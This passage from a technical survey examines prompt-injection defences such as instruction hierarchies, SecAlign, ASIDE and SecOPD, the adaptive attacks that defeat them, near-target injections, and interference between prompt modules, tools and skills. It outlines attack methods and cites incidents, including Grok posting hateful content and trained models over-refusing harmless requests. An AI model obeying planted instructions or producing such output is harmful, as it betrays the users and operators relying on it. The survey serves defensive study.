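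Strict separation may also be the wrong goal, because people sometimes want an agent to act on the instructions in a document.

### How the instruction hierarchy is trained

A rule with more than two levels can be less strict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposes that system messages outrank user messages, and user messages outrank tool outputs. Under this ranking, a model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction that is *aligned* with the higher-ranking ones. If the system message sets up a bot that sells cars, a user's request to speak Spanish is aligned, but a request to sell a car for one dollar is *misaligned*.

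For aligned instructions, Wallace and colleagues had a model write a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into parts. They placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if it could not proceed.

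For web search, the researchers also trained a second model to write injections, rewarding it whenever it fooled the first, and inserted its injections into search results. They then trained the first model to give the answer that matched the clean results. For simplicity, they treated every instruction on a web page as misaligned.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version trained the same way without them. Robustness improved on all the main tests, by up to 63%. The improvement carried over to kinds of attack that they had deliberately left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser, where it reached up to 34%. Describing the hierarchy in the system message, without the training, helped much less. However, the trained model became more likely to reject harmless requests on two tests, both of which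 they had designed to be confusing.

Models also learn a hierarchy from ordinary training. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that much modern training data consists of conversations with labelled roles, in which the assistant nearly always obeys the system message. A model trained on this data gives more weight to any text with a privileged label, so an application that labels text wrongly creates a vulnerability. For example, a skill's description has a privileged label even if a stranger wrote it.

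Real applications may need more levels than these. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five levels, with heavier penalties for worse violations, and reports that earlier published recipes stop at three or four. But adding levels doesn't resolve conflicts between instructions at the same level. The rubric and the tone module both come from the developer, so even a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly may let one interfere with the other.

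### Training on preferred and rejected answers

Wallace and colleagues showed the model good answers. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, showed it bad ones as well. Their method turns an ordinary collection of instructions and answers into triples:

1. Take an example with an instruction and some data, such as a request for a Python function and a description of what the function should do.
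2. Pick another example at random, such as a question about whether dinosaurs exist, and add its instruction to the data. This is the simulated injection.
3. Mark the Python function as the preferred answer and the answer about dinosaurs as the rejected one.

Both answers are already in the collection, so nobody has to write or label anything. The model then trains on the triples by *direct preference optimisation*, which minimises this quantity, the loss:

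L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here *x* is the input with its injection, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the model made before this training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. At the start the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and divides that of the rejected answer by 100, the number inside σ becomes 0.1 × (log 2 + log 100), about 0.53, and the loss falls to about 0.46.

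The penalty on the rejected answer matters because a language model has so many possible outputs that making one more likely does little to make any particular other one less likely. An earlier method, StruQ, rewarded only the preferred answer. Without a defence, attacks optimised by computer against each of two small open models succeeded 89% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 97% on Llama3-8B-Instruct. StruQ reduced these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign reduced them to 1% and 8%. The test was narrow, because an attack counted as successful only if the reply began with one particular word.

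A model trained on such triples may learn something its trainers did not intend. SecAlign always put the simulated injection at the end of the data. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with larger models, found that this had taught the model to ignore the last instruction in its input. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, the last instruction is often the user's own request, and the model could fail to respond to it at all. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 59.8% of the tasks before training and 15.5% after it. Its attack success rate on the same benchmark was 0%, but that is weaker evidence of security in a model that completes so few tasks.

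Moving about half of the injections to the start of the data largely fixed this. The model then completed 84.5% of the tasks, more than it had with no defence, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues also replaced the collection's old answers with the model's own, because the old ones were partly teaching it another model's style. Even training on GPT-5's answers, which were presumably better, left the model more vulnerable than training on its own.

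### What happens inside the model when roles conflict

Such training might fail because the model doesn't detect that two sources disagree, or because it detects the conflict but follows the wrong source. *Who is In Charge?* supports the second explanation. Its experiments used probes, here meaning classifiers like those of Ye and colleagues, to predict whether the model would follow the system message, the user or neither, and the probes could do so early in the model's processing. The model therefore detects a conflict between system and user but has no stable rule for resolving it.

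Appeals to authority, expertise or majority opinion produced the reverse pattern, in which the internal signs of conflict were weaker and the model consistently sided with the socially dominant party. Adjusting the activations to strengthen the system message's authority instead made the model more obedient to instructions from any source. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a text's style can outweigh its role marker.

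A more drastic remedy is to change how text enters the model. Each token normally enters as a list of numbers, its *embedding*, which is the same wherever the token appears. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token by a quarter turn, taking its numbers in pairs and replacing each pair (a, b) with (−b, a). The first layer would then receive different numbers for the word "score" in the résumé than for the same word in the rubric. The applicant couldn't change this by rewording the résumé, because the software decides which tokens are data.

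With this change and ordinary training that included no attacks, models of 7 to 13 billion parameters gained 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points on the separation score. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another. Evidently, a model can still obey instructions in its data fairly often even when the data is reliably marked. The method also requires deciding in advance which text is data, which is difficult for skill files.

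### From fixed attacks to adaptive ones

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), says that by mid-2025 the fixed attack texts in the early benchmarks no longer worked on the leading models of the time. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that resisting fixed attacks is weak evidence of security. They tested 12 published defences with *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had reported attack success rates near zero.

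All the attacks repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result and revised the text. A program revised the text in some attacks, and people did so in others, with more than 500 taking part in a competition. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo rose from 2% to 96%, and StruQ failed in every case tested. For two defences that rely on the wording of the prompt, attack success rates rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Separate detectors, which a later section covers, did little better. On a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

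Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker every advantage, including plenty of computing power, and counted a scenario as broken if any attempt on it worked. Someone who plants a line in a résumé normally gets one try and no feedback. That person could rehearse beforehand, but would probably need access to the same model. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that attacks developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5.

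With direct access to GPT-5, the best automated method tested had an average success rate of about 5%, and it succeeded at least once in four independent attempts on 30% of the cases. The two figures can't come from the same set of attempts, because four chances of 5% add up to at most 20%, but repetition does help the attacker.

A low attack success rate is therefore evidence only about the kinds of attacks, goals and number of tries tested. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true rate for attempts of that sort is probably below 1%, but an adaptive attacker looks for a different sort. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that researchers can at most try hard to break it and fail. A high rate is more informative because it shows that the defence fails under the conditions tested.

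Training can still make adaptive attacks harder. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, trace the weakness of earlier methods to the fact that they judge each response as a whole. A model under attack often does the user's task and the attacker's task in the same response, and a single score can't tell it which half was wrong. SecOPD scores every token. The model writes a response to an input that contains an injection, and a frozen copy of the original model, which receives the same input without the injection, rates how likely it would have been to write each token:

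Aₜ = log π₀(zₜ | clean input, earlier tokens) − log π(zₜ | attacked input, earlier tokens)

Training encourages the token zₜ if Aₜ is positive and discourages it if Aₜ is negative. Tokens that answer the user are about as likely with the injection as without it, but tokens that answer the attacker are very unlikely without it, so their Aₜ is strongly negative.

Peng and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each defence and gave it ten tries at each case. It succeeded in 97.9% of cases against the undefended Qwen3.6-27B, 94.0% against a version trained with Meta-SecAlign, and 9.0% against SecOPD. This is a large improvement, but the people who built the defence ran the test, and it covered only one kind of adaptive attack on single-turn tasks. In their agent test, which used fixed attacks, SecOPD did only slightly better than Meta-SecAlign, with attack success rates of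 4.7% and 5.5% respectively.

### The arena and the swarm

For some time, people were the most reliable source of new attacks on the leading commercial models. The security company Gray Swan ran a public contest in which participants planted injections for agents to find, and they got past the defences of models from several makers. Kurakin and colleagues report that by the autumn of 2026, attacks from this contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. These were *transfer attacks*, texts that had already worked elsewhere and that testers replayed against the new model. The new model was therefore still tested against a fixed list, although a much better one than the lists of 2024.

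Kurakin and colleagues wanted to know whether the problem was solved or the existing tests were too limited to expose it. They suspected that many tests confuse the ability to refuse harmful requests with the ability to ignore instructions from the wrong source. If a planted instruction tells an agent to steal passwords, the agent may refuse because it recognises theft, even if it would follow a web page's instructions on any other subject. So they gave the attacker harmless goals. In one of their 100 scenarios, the user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the planted text tells it to record a set of blood pressure readings. Recording them harms nobody, but the user didn't ask for it, so an agent that does it has obeyed the wrong source.

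The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Together they could query the target model up to 320 times per scenario. An attack succeeded only if the target called the right tool with almost exactly the right details. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt. The Gemini models ran without the additional defences Google places around them.

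| Target model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 queries | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 queries | Strongest attacker, all 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

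Models have improved. Gemini 4 Argon held out in two thirds of the scenarios against an attack that almost always beat Gemini 3.6 Flash. But it resisted every attack by the weaker attacker, so testing with that attacker alone would have missed its failures. The three open-weight models, though capable, had almost no resistance. Better models are also better attackers, so resistance measured this year may not hold against next year's attackers, even if the target model stays the same.

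These numbers do not mean that a third of attempted thefts would succeed against Gemini 4 Argon. Recognising harm gives a model some protection, although an attacker can sometimes build a harmful result from steps that each look innocent. Kurakin and colleagues also ran a version of their attack against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with its outside defences switched on, in 80 AgentDojo scenarios whose goals are openly malicious. The attack succeeded in six. That result is much less alarming than the 1% in the table, but the goals alone can't explain the difference, because the attacker was a weaker model with only 25 queries per scenario. The report recommends against relying on the model's training alone.

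### Injections that resemble the task

The blood pressure readings had nothing to do with tutoring, so a model could resist that kind of injection by rejecting anything off topic. It would still be vulnerable to a planted instruction that stays on topic. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this *near-target prompt injection* in *On Task, Off Track*. The attacker aims for a response that looks legitimate but contains an error or something harmful. In their example, a user asks for an announcement of a workshop that begins at 10 a.m., and the planted instruction asks for the same announcement with the time changed to 11.

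They wrote near-target instructions for tasks from ten existing datasets, such as answering questions about a document, summarising it or completing code. Some instructions were meant to produce an incorrect answer, and others a harmful one, such as a summary that also discloses a private phone number. They used ordinary injections with unrelated goals, such as advertising a product, for comparison. They tested every model on the same plain instructions, without adapting them, and made three attempts per task. The table gives the share of tasks in which at least one attempt succeeded.

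| Model | Unrelated goal | Incorrect answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign (70B) | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

Meta-SecAlign's row suggests why training didn't prevent this. The simulated injections in its training came from other, randomly chosen examples, so they nearly always changed the subject, and a model could do well by learning to ignore such changes. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass almost any security review on its rate for unrelated goals, but it gave the attacker's wrong answer in a third of the tasks.

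In some of these failures, the model may have treated the planted text as fact more than as an instruction. A model that has to answer from a document must take its facts from that document, and a planted sentence about the starting time can read like a correction. Gong and colleagues also ran the commercial and open-weight models with reasoning turned off or set low, which may have made them easier to mislead than in normal use. Their checks otherwise seem sound. Three experts reviewed a sample of the wrong answers the attacks were meant to produce and agreed that 91.3% were wrong. The automatic judge of whether an attack succeeded matched the experts' verdicts more than 90% of the time.

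Tool-using agents had the same weakness. In AgentDojo, near-target instructions that aimed at an incorrect action succeeded in 7.5% to 32.4% of the places tested, while ordinary injections succeeded in 1.5% to 5.9%. This comparison is less exact, because a near-target attack counted as successful once the agent made the wrong tool call, whereas an ordinary one had to change the state of the simulated environment. One near-target attack raised a recurring payment from 50 to 51 but kept the correct recipient and date.

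Which model resists best also depends on the attacker's goal. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the hardest to push into an incorrect answer, and Claude Opus 5 was marginally the hardest to push into a harmful one. Resistance to incorrect answers matters more for the hiring assistant, because an applicant who wants an interview has no use for the company's passwords and needs only a believable score of 4 where the rubric gives a 3.

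## Unintended interference between prompt modules

The communications officer's sentence about warmth raised an applicant's score from 3 to 4 with no attacker involved. Training a model to rank its sources does not prevent this, because the tone module and the rubric have the same rank. Some developers call the effect "instruction bleed". In June 2026, Lin and Liu formally named it *compositional behavioural leakage* and gave a definition that developers can test.

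### The formal definition

Let M = {m₁, …, mₙ} be the set of modules in the context. The focal module is mᵢ. Somebody makes an edit *e* to a different module, mⱼ, and M′ is the set after that edit. The effect of the edit on the focal module is

Δᵢ(e) = Eₓ[ sᵢ(x; M′) − sᵢ(x; M) ]

Here *x* is one input, such as a résumé, and sᵢ(x; M) is the focal module's score or decision for that input when the context contains M. Eₓ is the average over inputs. The comparison is *paired*, matching each résumé's new score with its old one, so differences between strong and weak applicants cancel out. If four résumés score 2, 3, 3 and 5 before the edit and 2, 4, 3 and 5 after it, Δ is 0.25.

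Lin and Liu count this as leakage if nobody intended the edit to affect the focal module and the 95% confidence interval for Δ excludes zero. They also describe a stricter test, which compares the focal module in the full set with the same module alone. For the hiring assistant, that would mean also scoring résumés with only the rubric.

The definition misses changes that cancel out. An edit that raises half the applicants' scores by one point and lowers the other half by one has a Δ of zero, although it changes every score. The result also depends on how many inputs the developer tests. With a dozen résumés, a real shift may go undetected, while with a hundred thousand, a trivial one will count as leakage. A developer therefore needs to check the size of Δ and the individual changes, as well as whether the interval excludes zero.

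### The job-scoring experiment

Lin and Liu applied the definition to career-ops, the pipeline for evaluating job advertisements, which they ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Unlike the hiring assistant, it rates jobs for a candidate, on a scale from 1 to 5. They measured its rating of how well the candidate's background fits the job, one of several dimensions in its rubric. They ran 12 job descriptions three times under each of four conditions, 144 trials in all.

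| Condition | Change to the other modules | Mean score | Shift (Δ) | Cohen's d | 95% interval for the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 2.72 | – | – | – |
| Volume | A new 200-line module for evaluating recipes | 2.69 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.19 to +0.11 |
| Content | A "Professional Chef" entry in a shared table of job types, with a note on evaluating culinary jobs | 2.89 | +0.17 | 0.63 | +0.03 to +0.31 |
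| Form | Different heading levels, emoji markers and order of sections | 2.64 | −0.08 | −0.29 | −0.25 to +0.08 |

Cohen's *d* is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the 12 jobs' shifts. Only the content edit had a detectable effect. It raised the scores of 8 of the 12 jobs, none of which related to cooking. No recommendation changed under any condition. Lin and Liu consider this a danger because ordinary quality checks cover decisions and would miss a drift in the scores behind them. They add that such drift can distort rankings. That harm depends on whether some jobs gain more than others, because a uniform rise of 0.17 would leave a ranking unchanged. A sample of 12 jobs is too small to establish whether the gains differ.

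The statistical evidence is borderline. For 12 paired differences, the usual *t* statistic is d × √12 = 0.63 × 3.46, or about 2.18, just below the two-sided 5% threshold of 2.20. The standard interval for the shift runs from just below zero to about +0.34. Lin and Liu's interval is narrower because they used a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws 12 shifts at random from the 12 observed ones and takes the middle 95% of the averages. This method tends to understate the uncertainty when there are so few observations. They also announce a secondary Wilcoxon signed-rank test with a correction for multiple comparisons, but give no results from it in the main text or either appendix.

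Lin and Liu detected no general effect of added text and no effect of format in the other two conditions. This does not rule out either effect, although they write that it does. The interval for format extends to −0.25, a bigger shift than the one they detected for content.

It is also unclear whether the edit was to an unrelated module. Lin and Liu call the chef entry irrelevant, yet they chose this score as their main outcome because it depends most directly on the table they edited. Their edit is more like adding a job category to the hiring assistant's rubric than changing its tone module. A chef entry still shouldn't change the score of a job outside cooking, so the effect, if real, is unwanted. But it is weaker evidence that editing a separate module would do the same. The recipe module was separate, and the score moved by only 0.03. Similarly, *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) reports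 that, in tests on seven models, adding a skill for a different job changed nothing, while adding a second skill for the same job did considerable damage (see the next section).

In another abstract of the same work, Lin and Liu attribute the effect to "coverage-bounded composition", the idea that models combine instructions reliably only when the combination resembles something in their training data. The experiment did not measure how familiar any combination was, so it can't support that explanation over others. It also covered only one model and one application. Lin and Liu make three predictions that still need testing: the effect will vary between models, it will be larger for scores closer in meaning to the edited module, and larger edits will change more recommendations.

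### Instructions that conflict

The evidence is stronger where two instructions plainly get in each other's way. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, took 22 instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required heading, and tested all 231 pairs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. For instructions A and B they calculated

interaction = P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)

where each P is the share of responses that satisfy the instruction. If the model follows each of two instructions 90% of the time and they don't affect each other, it should satisfy both 81% of the time. A much lower figure means that they conflict.

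Fifteen pairs are logically impossible to satisfy. For example, a JSON response can't also contain markdown headings. Of the other 216 pairs, about 12% failed significantly more often than expected from the individual rates. Oddly, the interval that Anand and Chattaraj report for this share, 4.6% to 11.6%, lies just below it. For example, the model never produced a response with both exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions, although the two are compatible.

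The model gives no warning when it drops an instruction. In one case, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions, and following the one to return JSON made it break four others. In a multi-prompt application, those instructions might come from several people, none of whom would see an error. Mason found contradictions of this sort in vendors' prompts for shipping products, as a later section describes.

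A line about style can also override a rule about content without contradicting it. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, produced hateful posts calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update had unexpectedly restored discarded instructions, which were live for 16 hours. xAI then ran *ablations*, experiments that remove parts of a system to find which ones matter, and traced the behaviour to three lines.

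According to the statement reproduced in Willison (2025), one of the lines told Grok to "Understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect that in its reply. Another told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. xAI concluded that the lines had led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances and go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech. xAI was explaining its own failure and gave no measurements. The remaining line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and was presumably meant to change the content of its answers. The line about tone is therefore a better example of unintended interference, and it closely resembles the officer's edit.

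In a less dramatic case, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026 to make the agent less wordy. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, the instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic says that this instruction "in combination with other prompt changes" hurt the quality of the agent's code, and it withdrew the instruction after four days. Two unrelated faults also affected Claude Code that spring, and Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems users reported.

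Anthropic withdrew the line after ablations on a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one of them for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A rule about the form of an answer can cause a much larger drop. Mittal (2026), reviewed in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), combined such rules with tasks of increasing difficulty. In one model, a rule cut accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%.

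### How many instructions a model can follow

Models may follow even compatible instructions less reliably when there are many of them. In July 2025, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* by Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested 20 models on writing a business report that contained up to 500 specified words. The best model included 68% of the words when given all 500. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* (2026) repeated the test in May 2026 and had to make it much harder. Apart from one dip, GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, while Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI applications, concludes that leading models can now handle around 2,000 instructions, up from 200 or 300, and that developers have less need to keep skill files short.

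The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, as Arize partly acknowledges. Including a word is an unusually easy instruction to follow, because nothing written later in the report can undo it. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested models on 36 kinds of instruction, many of which a model has to keep track of throughout its answer, such as writing an exact number of sentences. GPT-5.5 was again the best model, but when given seven of these instructions it followed all of them less than half the time. Of the 15 models, 12 fell below half with three or fewer.

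Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested prompts with five rules about structure and the rest about words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its responses when there were 10 rules, 75% when there were 20, 24% when there were 40 and none when there were 80. The other four models also scored at or near zero with 80 rules.

Part of this decline is plain arithmetic. A model that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, with independent failures, will follow all of them in only 1.7% of its responses. Interference is whatever makes a rule fail more often because the other rules are there. Vasileva measured that as well. Averaged over the models, the chance that a response satisfied any particular instruction out of *k* was roughly

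72% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

which is 72% for an instruction on its own and 41% for the same instruction among eight. In this sense each additional instruction did make the others less reliable.

Researchers disagree about whether particular pairs of instructions cause the failures. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The strongest correlations were between instructions that depend on the same feature of the text. If the model writes the wrong number of sentences, for example, every instruction that refers to the number of sentences fails. The independence is only approximate, since models satisfied all eight instructions in 5.7% of cases, compared with the 0.08% expected if each instruction were satisfied independently at the average rate of 41%. Part of this gap arises because that average combines strong and weak models.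 *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025), however, identifies growing tension and conflict between instructions as an important cause of the decline.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers chose their instructions. Vasileva's software discarded combinations that no response could satisfy, which were about 98% of the candidates at 12 instructions. Anand and Chattaraj combined instructions at random and kept the impossible combinations because, they argued, nobody screens real prompts for them. In their test, the average share of instructions followed fell from about 96% with one instruction to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini with 20 instructions. Joining modules by different authors is more like Anand and Chattaraj's test than Vasileva's.

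All these numbers depend on the test, so none of them is a safe limit for a prompt. Kutomanov tried to define a standard unit of load, a rule that replaces one word with another in meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, could follow about 37 or 38 such rules at 95% accuracy, but only half as many when every word needed replacing. Harada and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, could predict a model's success from the number of instructions alone, with an error of about 10%. By Kutomanov's account, their results also depended heavily on the grader. With ten instructions, a judge model rated 66% of responses as following all of them, while a program that checked the same requirement passed 21%.

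### The cost of instructions that agents do follow

An instruction can affect the rest of an agent's work even if the agent follows it correctly. Many software projects include a rule file for coding agents, named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether these files help. Four models, each in a suitable coding agent, attempted 138 new tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. They attempted each task with the developers' file, with an agent-generated file, and with no file. They also attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark, with and without a generated file.

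The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the generated files lowered it by 2 points on the new tasks and 0.5 points on the benchmark. None of these changes was statistically significant. But the generated files significantly increased the cost, by 20% on the benchmark and 23% on the new tasks, and the developers' files increased it by up to 19%.

The agents did respond to the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. With a file present, they also ran more tests, read and searched more of the project, and generated more reasoning. GPT-5.1 Mini often searched for the file and reread it, although its text was already in the context.

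Most of this behaviour is intended, since people who tell an agent to run the tests want it to do so. Only the extra expense is a side effect. The study is therefore weak evidence of interference, but it shows that a developer who measures only task success can miss a substantial change in how the agent works. It is also limited evidence that the files don't reduce success. The agents made one attempt per task, all in Python, and a sample of that size could easily miss a real difference of two or three points. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) notes that another study that year found savings in time and tokens but did not control for how the file's text reached the agent.

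### Carry-over from earlier text

Suppose the hiring assistant's memory file records that a manager wants five years of experience, later that four will do, and later still that three are enough. The model should use the last note, but the earlier ones are still in its context and look much the same. Psychologists call it *proactive interference* when earlier learning makes newer information harder to recall.

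In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested language models for proactive interference, in which earlier information disrupts recall of later information. They gave each model a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as tools or landforms. Each category received a new word between 3 and 400 times, with updates to different categories mixed at random. At the end, the model had to give the latest word for each category. The prompt names the categories and the right answer is always the last entry for each, so the model doesn't have to search for an obscure fact.

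Each doubling of the number of updates lowered a model's accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. The wrong answers were mostly earlier words from the same category. Larger models stayed accurate through more updates, but a longer context window made no significant difference. When the updates came in strict sequence instead of a random mixture, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a threshold and then dropped abruptly.

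More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the length fixed while increasing the number of categories to track. Accuracy declined in the same way. According to Kutomanov's summary, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two categories to below 5% with 46. Telling the models to forget the earlier entries, or marking most of them as outdated, barely helped.

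Lin and Liu cite Wang and Sun's work as a reason to expect earlier modules to disturb later ones in general, which is a considerable extrapolation. The old and new entries in Wang and Sun's test are competing answers to the same question, whereas a tone module and a rubric answer different questions. The result applies much more directly to memories that accumulate superseded notes, and to rule files that state an old and a new version of the same rule. In those cases, deleting the old text is likely to work better than adding a line that cancels it. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may tolerate more updates.

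### Layout, position and wording

Changes that preserve the meaning of a prompt can also affect the output. As Eliav recounts, Sclar and colleagues showed in 2024 that differences in spacing, separators and capital letters could change some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, though that figure is an extreme from older models. In Eliav's own test, switching between markdown and plain text changed a model's compliance with the rules by about five points at most, and no format was reliably best. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message had at least as large an effect in most models, but the direction varied. With 160 rules, the move raised compliance by 6.6 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by 8.7 in Gemini 3.5 Flash.

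Gemini 3.5 Flash had one large failure that is not visible in the averages. With 80 rules, the share it followed was 15 points lower when the rules were in a table than when they were in plain text. Its responses often contained no essay, only the end of what looked like a private check of the rules. Layout can also affect how well a model answers questions about documents. When Eliav gave Claude Haiku 4.5 about 128,000 tokens of invented facts, it answered 38% of the questions correctly from plain text and 82% to 87% from the same facts in the other three formats.

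These experiments changed the format of the text that the model had to use. There is much less evidence on whether the format of one module affects a different module. Lin and Liu tested this in their form condition and detected no effect. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) found signs of an effect from wording. Mason divided Claude Code's system prompt into 56 blocks, translated it into three other languages, and removed blocks one at a time. Mason used 22 test questions, always in English, to measure how well Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the 22 blocks that were safe to remove.

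In English, removing any of these blocks lowered the average score. Without the block that forbids estimates of how long a task will take, the score fell by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. One question out of 22 can account for at most 0.045 of that drop, so the model must also have become worse at following other instructions. In Spanish, removing the same block raised the score by 0.08, possibly because the block had interfered with other instructions.

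Mason suspected that a series of commands has a different force in Spanish, and rewrote three of the Spanish blocks as statements of fact. For instance, an order to use a tool very frequently became a statement that the tool's frequency of use is very high. Before the rewrite, removing blocks in pairs raised the score by an average of 0.010. Afterwards, it lowered the score by 0.055. Some of the change was in how the model followed blocks that Mason had not rewritten.

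If that result holds, an editor who rephrases one module can alter the effect of another. The evidence comes from three trials per question with one small model, which also graded some of its own answers (the paper gives the number of such questions as 7 in one place and 18 in another). An average of 0.010 is hardly distinguishable from zero, so the Spanish blocks may not have been competing much in the first place. The fall of 0.14 in English is harder to dismiss. A sentence about time estimates seems to have been helping the model follow instructions on other subjects, and a developer who deleted it as unnecessary would have had no reason to check whether the model still followed those instructions.

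## Competition between tools and between skills

A rubric or tone module applies whenever it is in the context, but a tool or skill has its main effect only if the model picks it based on a short description. If the model picks at most one tool per request, a new tool that takes 12% of requests must take them from other tools or from cases where the model would have used no tool. A new skill can also make the model less likely to open the right skill, even if the model never opens the new one.

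### Choosing from a description

With MCP, the application asks each connected server for a list of its tools and puts the lists in the model's context. According to *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), the model receives the server's name, the tool's name, a description and the inputs the tool accepts. It doesn't receive the tool's code, so if two tools do the same job, it can distinguish them only by how their developers described them. For a skill, it receives only the name and the short description.

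Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, measured how evenly models choose among tools that can all do the job. They built ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as five weather services, with 100 requests for each group. For each group they calculated

δ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

where K is the number of tools in the group and Pᵢ is the share of requests for which the model chose tool *i*. A model with no preference would choose each of the five tools 20% of the time, and δ would be zero. If it chooses one tool 60% of the time and each of the others 10%, δ is 0.4, so 40% of its choices would have to change to make them even.

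They ran each request five times and rotated the list so every tool came first once. Across seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, the average δ ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. The same calculation for positions in the list gave 0.17 to 0.50, and models relied more on position when no tool stood out. The best predictor of a tool's share of the choices was how closely its description matched the request in meaning, although the measured features explained less than 40% of the variation. When the researchers replaced the favourite tool's description with random text, about 42% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices shifted.

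A developer can draw requests away from rival tools by rewriting a tool's description. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports that servers whose descriptions met its quality standard gained up to 260% in selection probability when they competed with equivalent servers. Attackers exploit the model's reliance on descriptions by writing malicious ones, but an honest developer who writes a clear description also changes how often the model uses other developers' tools.

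### Tool-space interference

In September 2025, Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* named the wider problem. *Tool-space interference* occurs when otherwise reasonable tools or agents, present together, make the whole system less effective. The agent may take more steps, use more tokens, recover badly from errors or fail the task.

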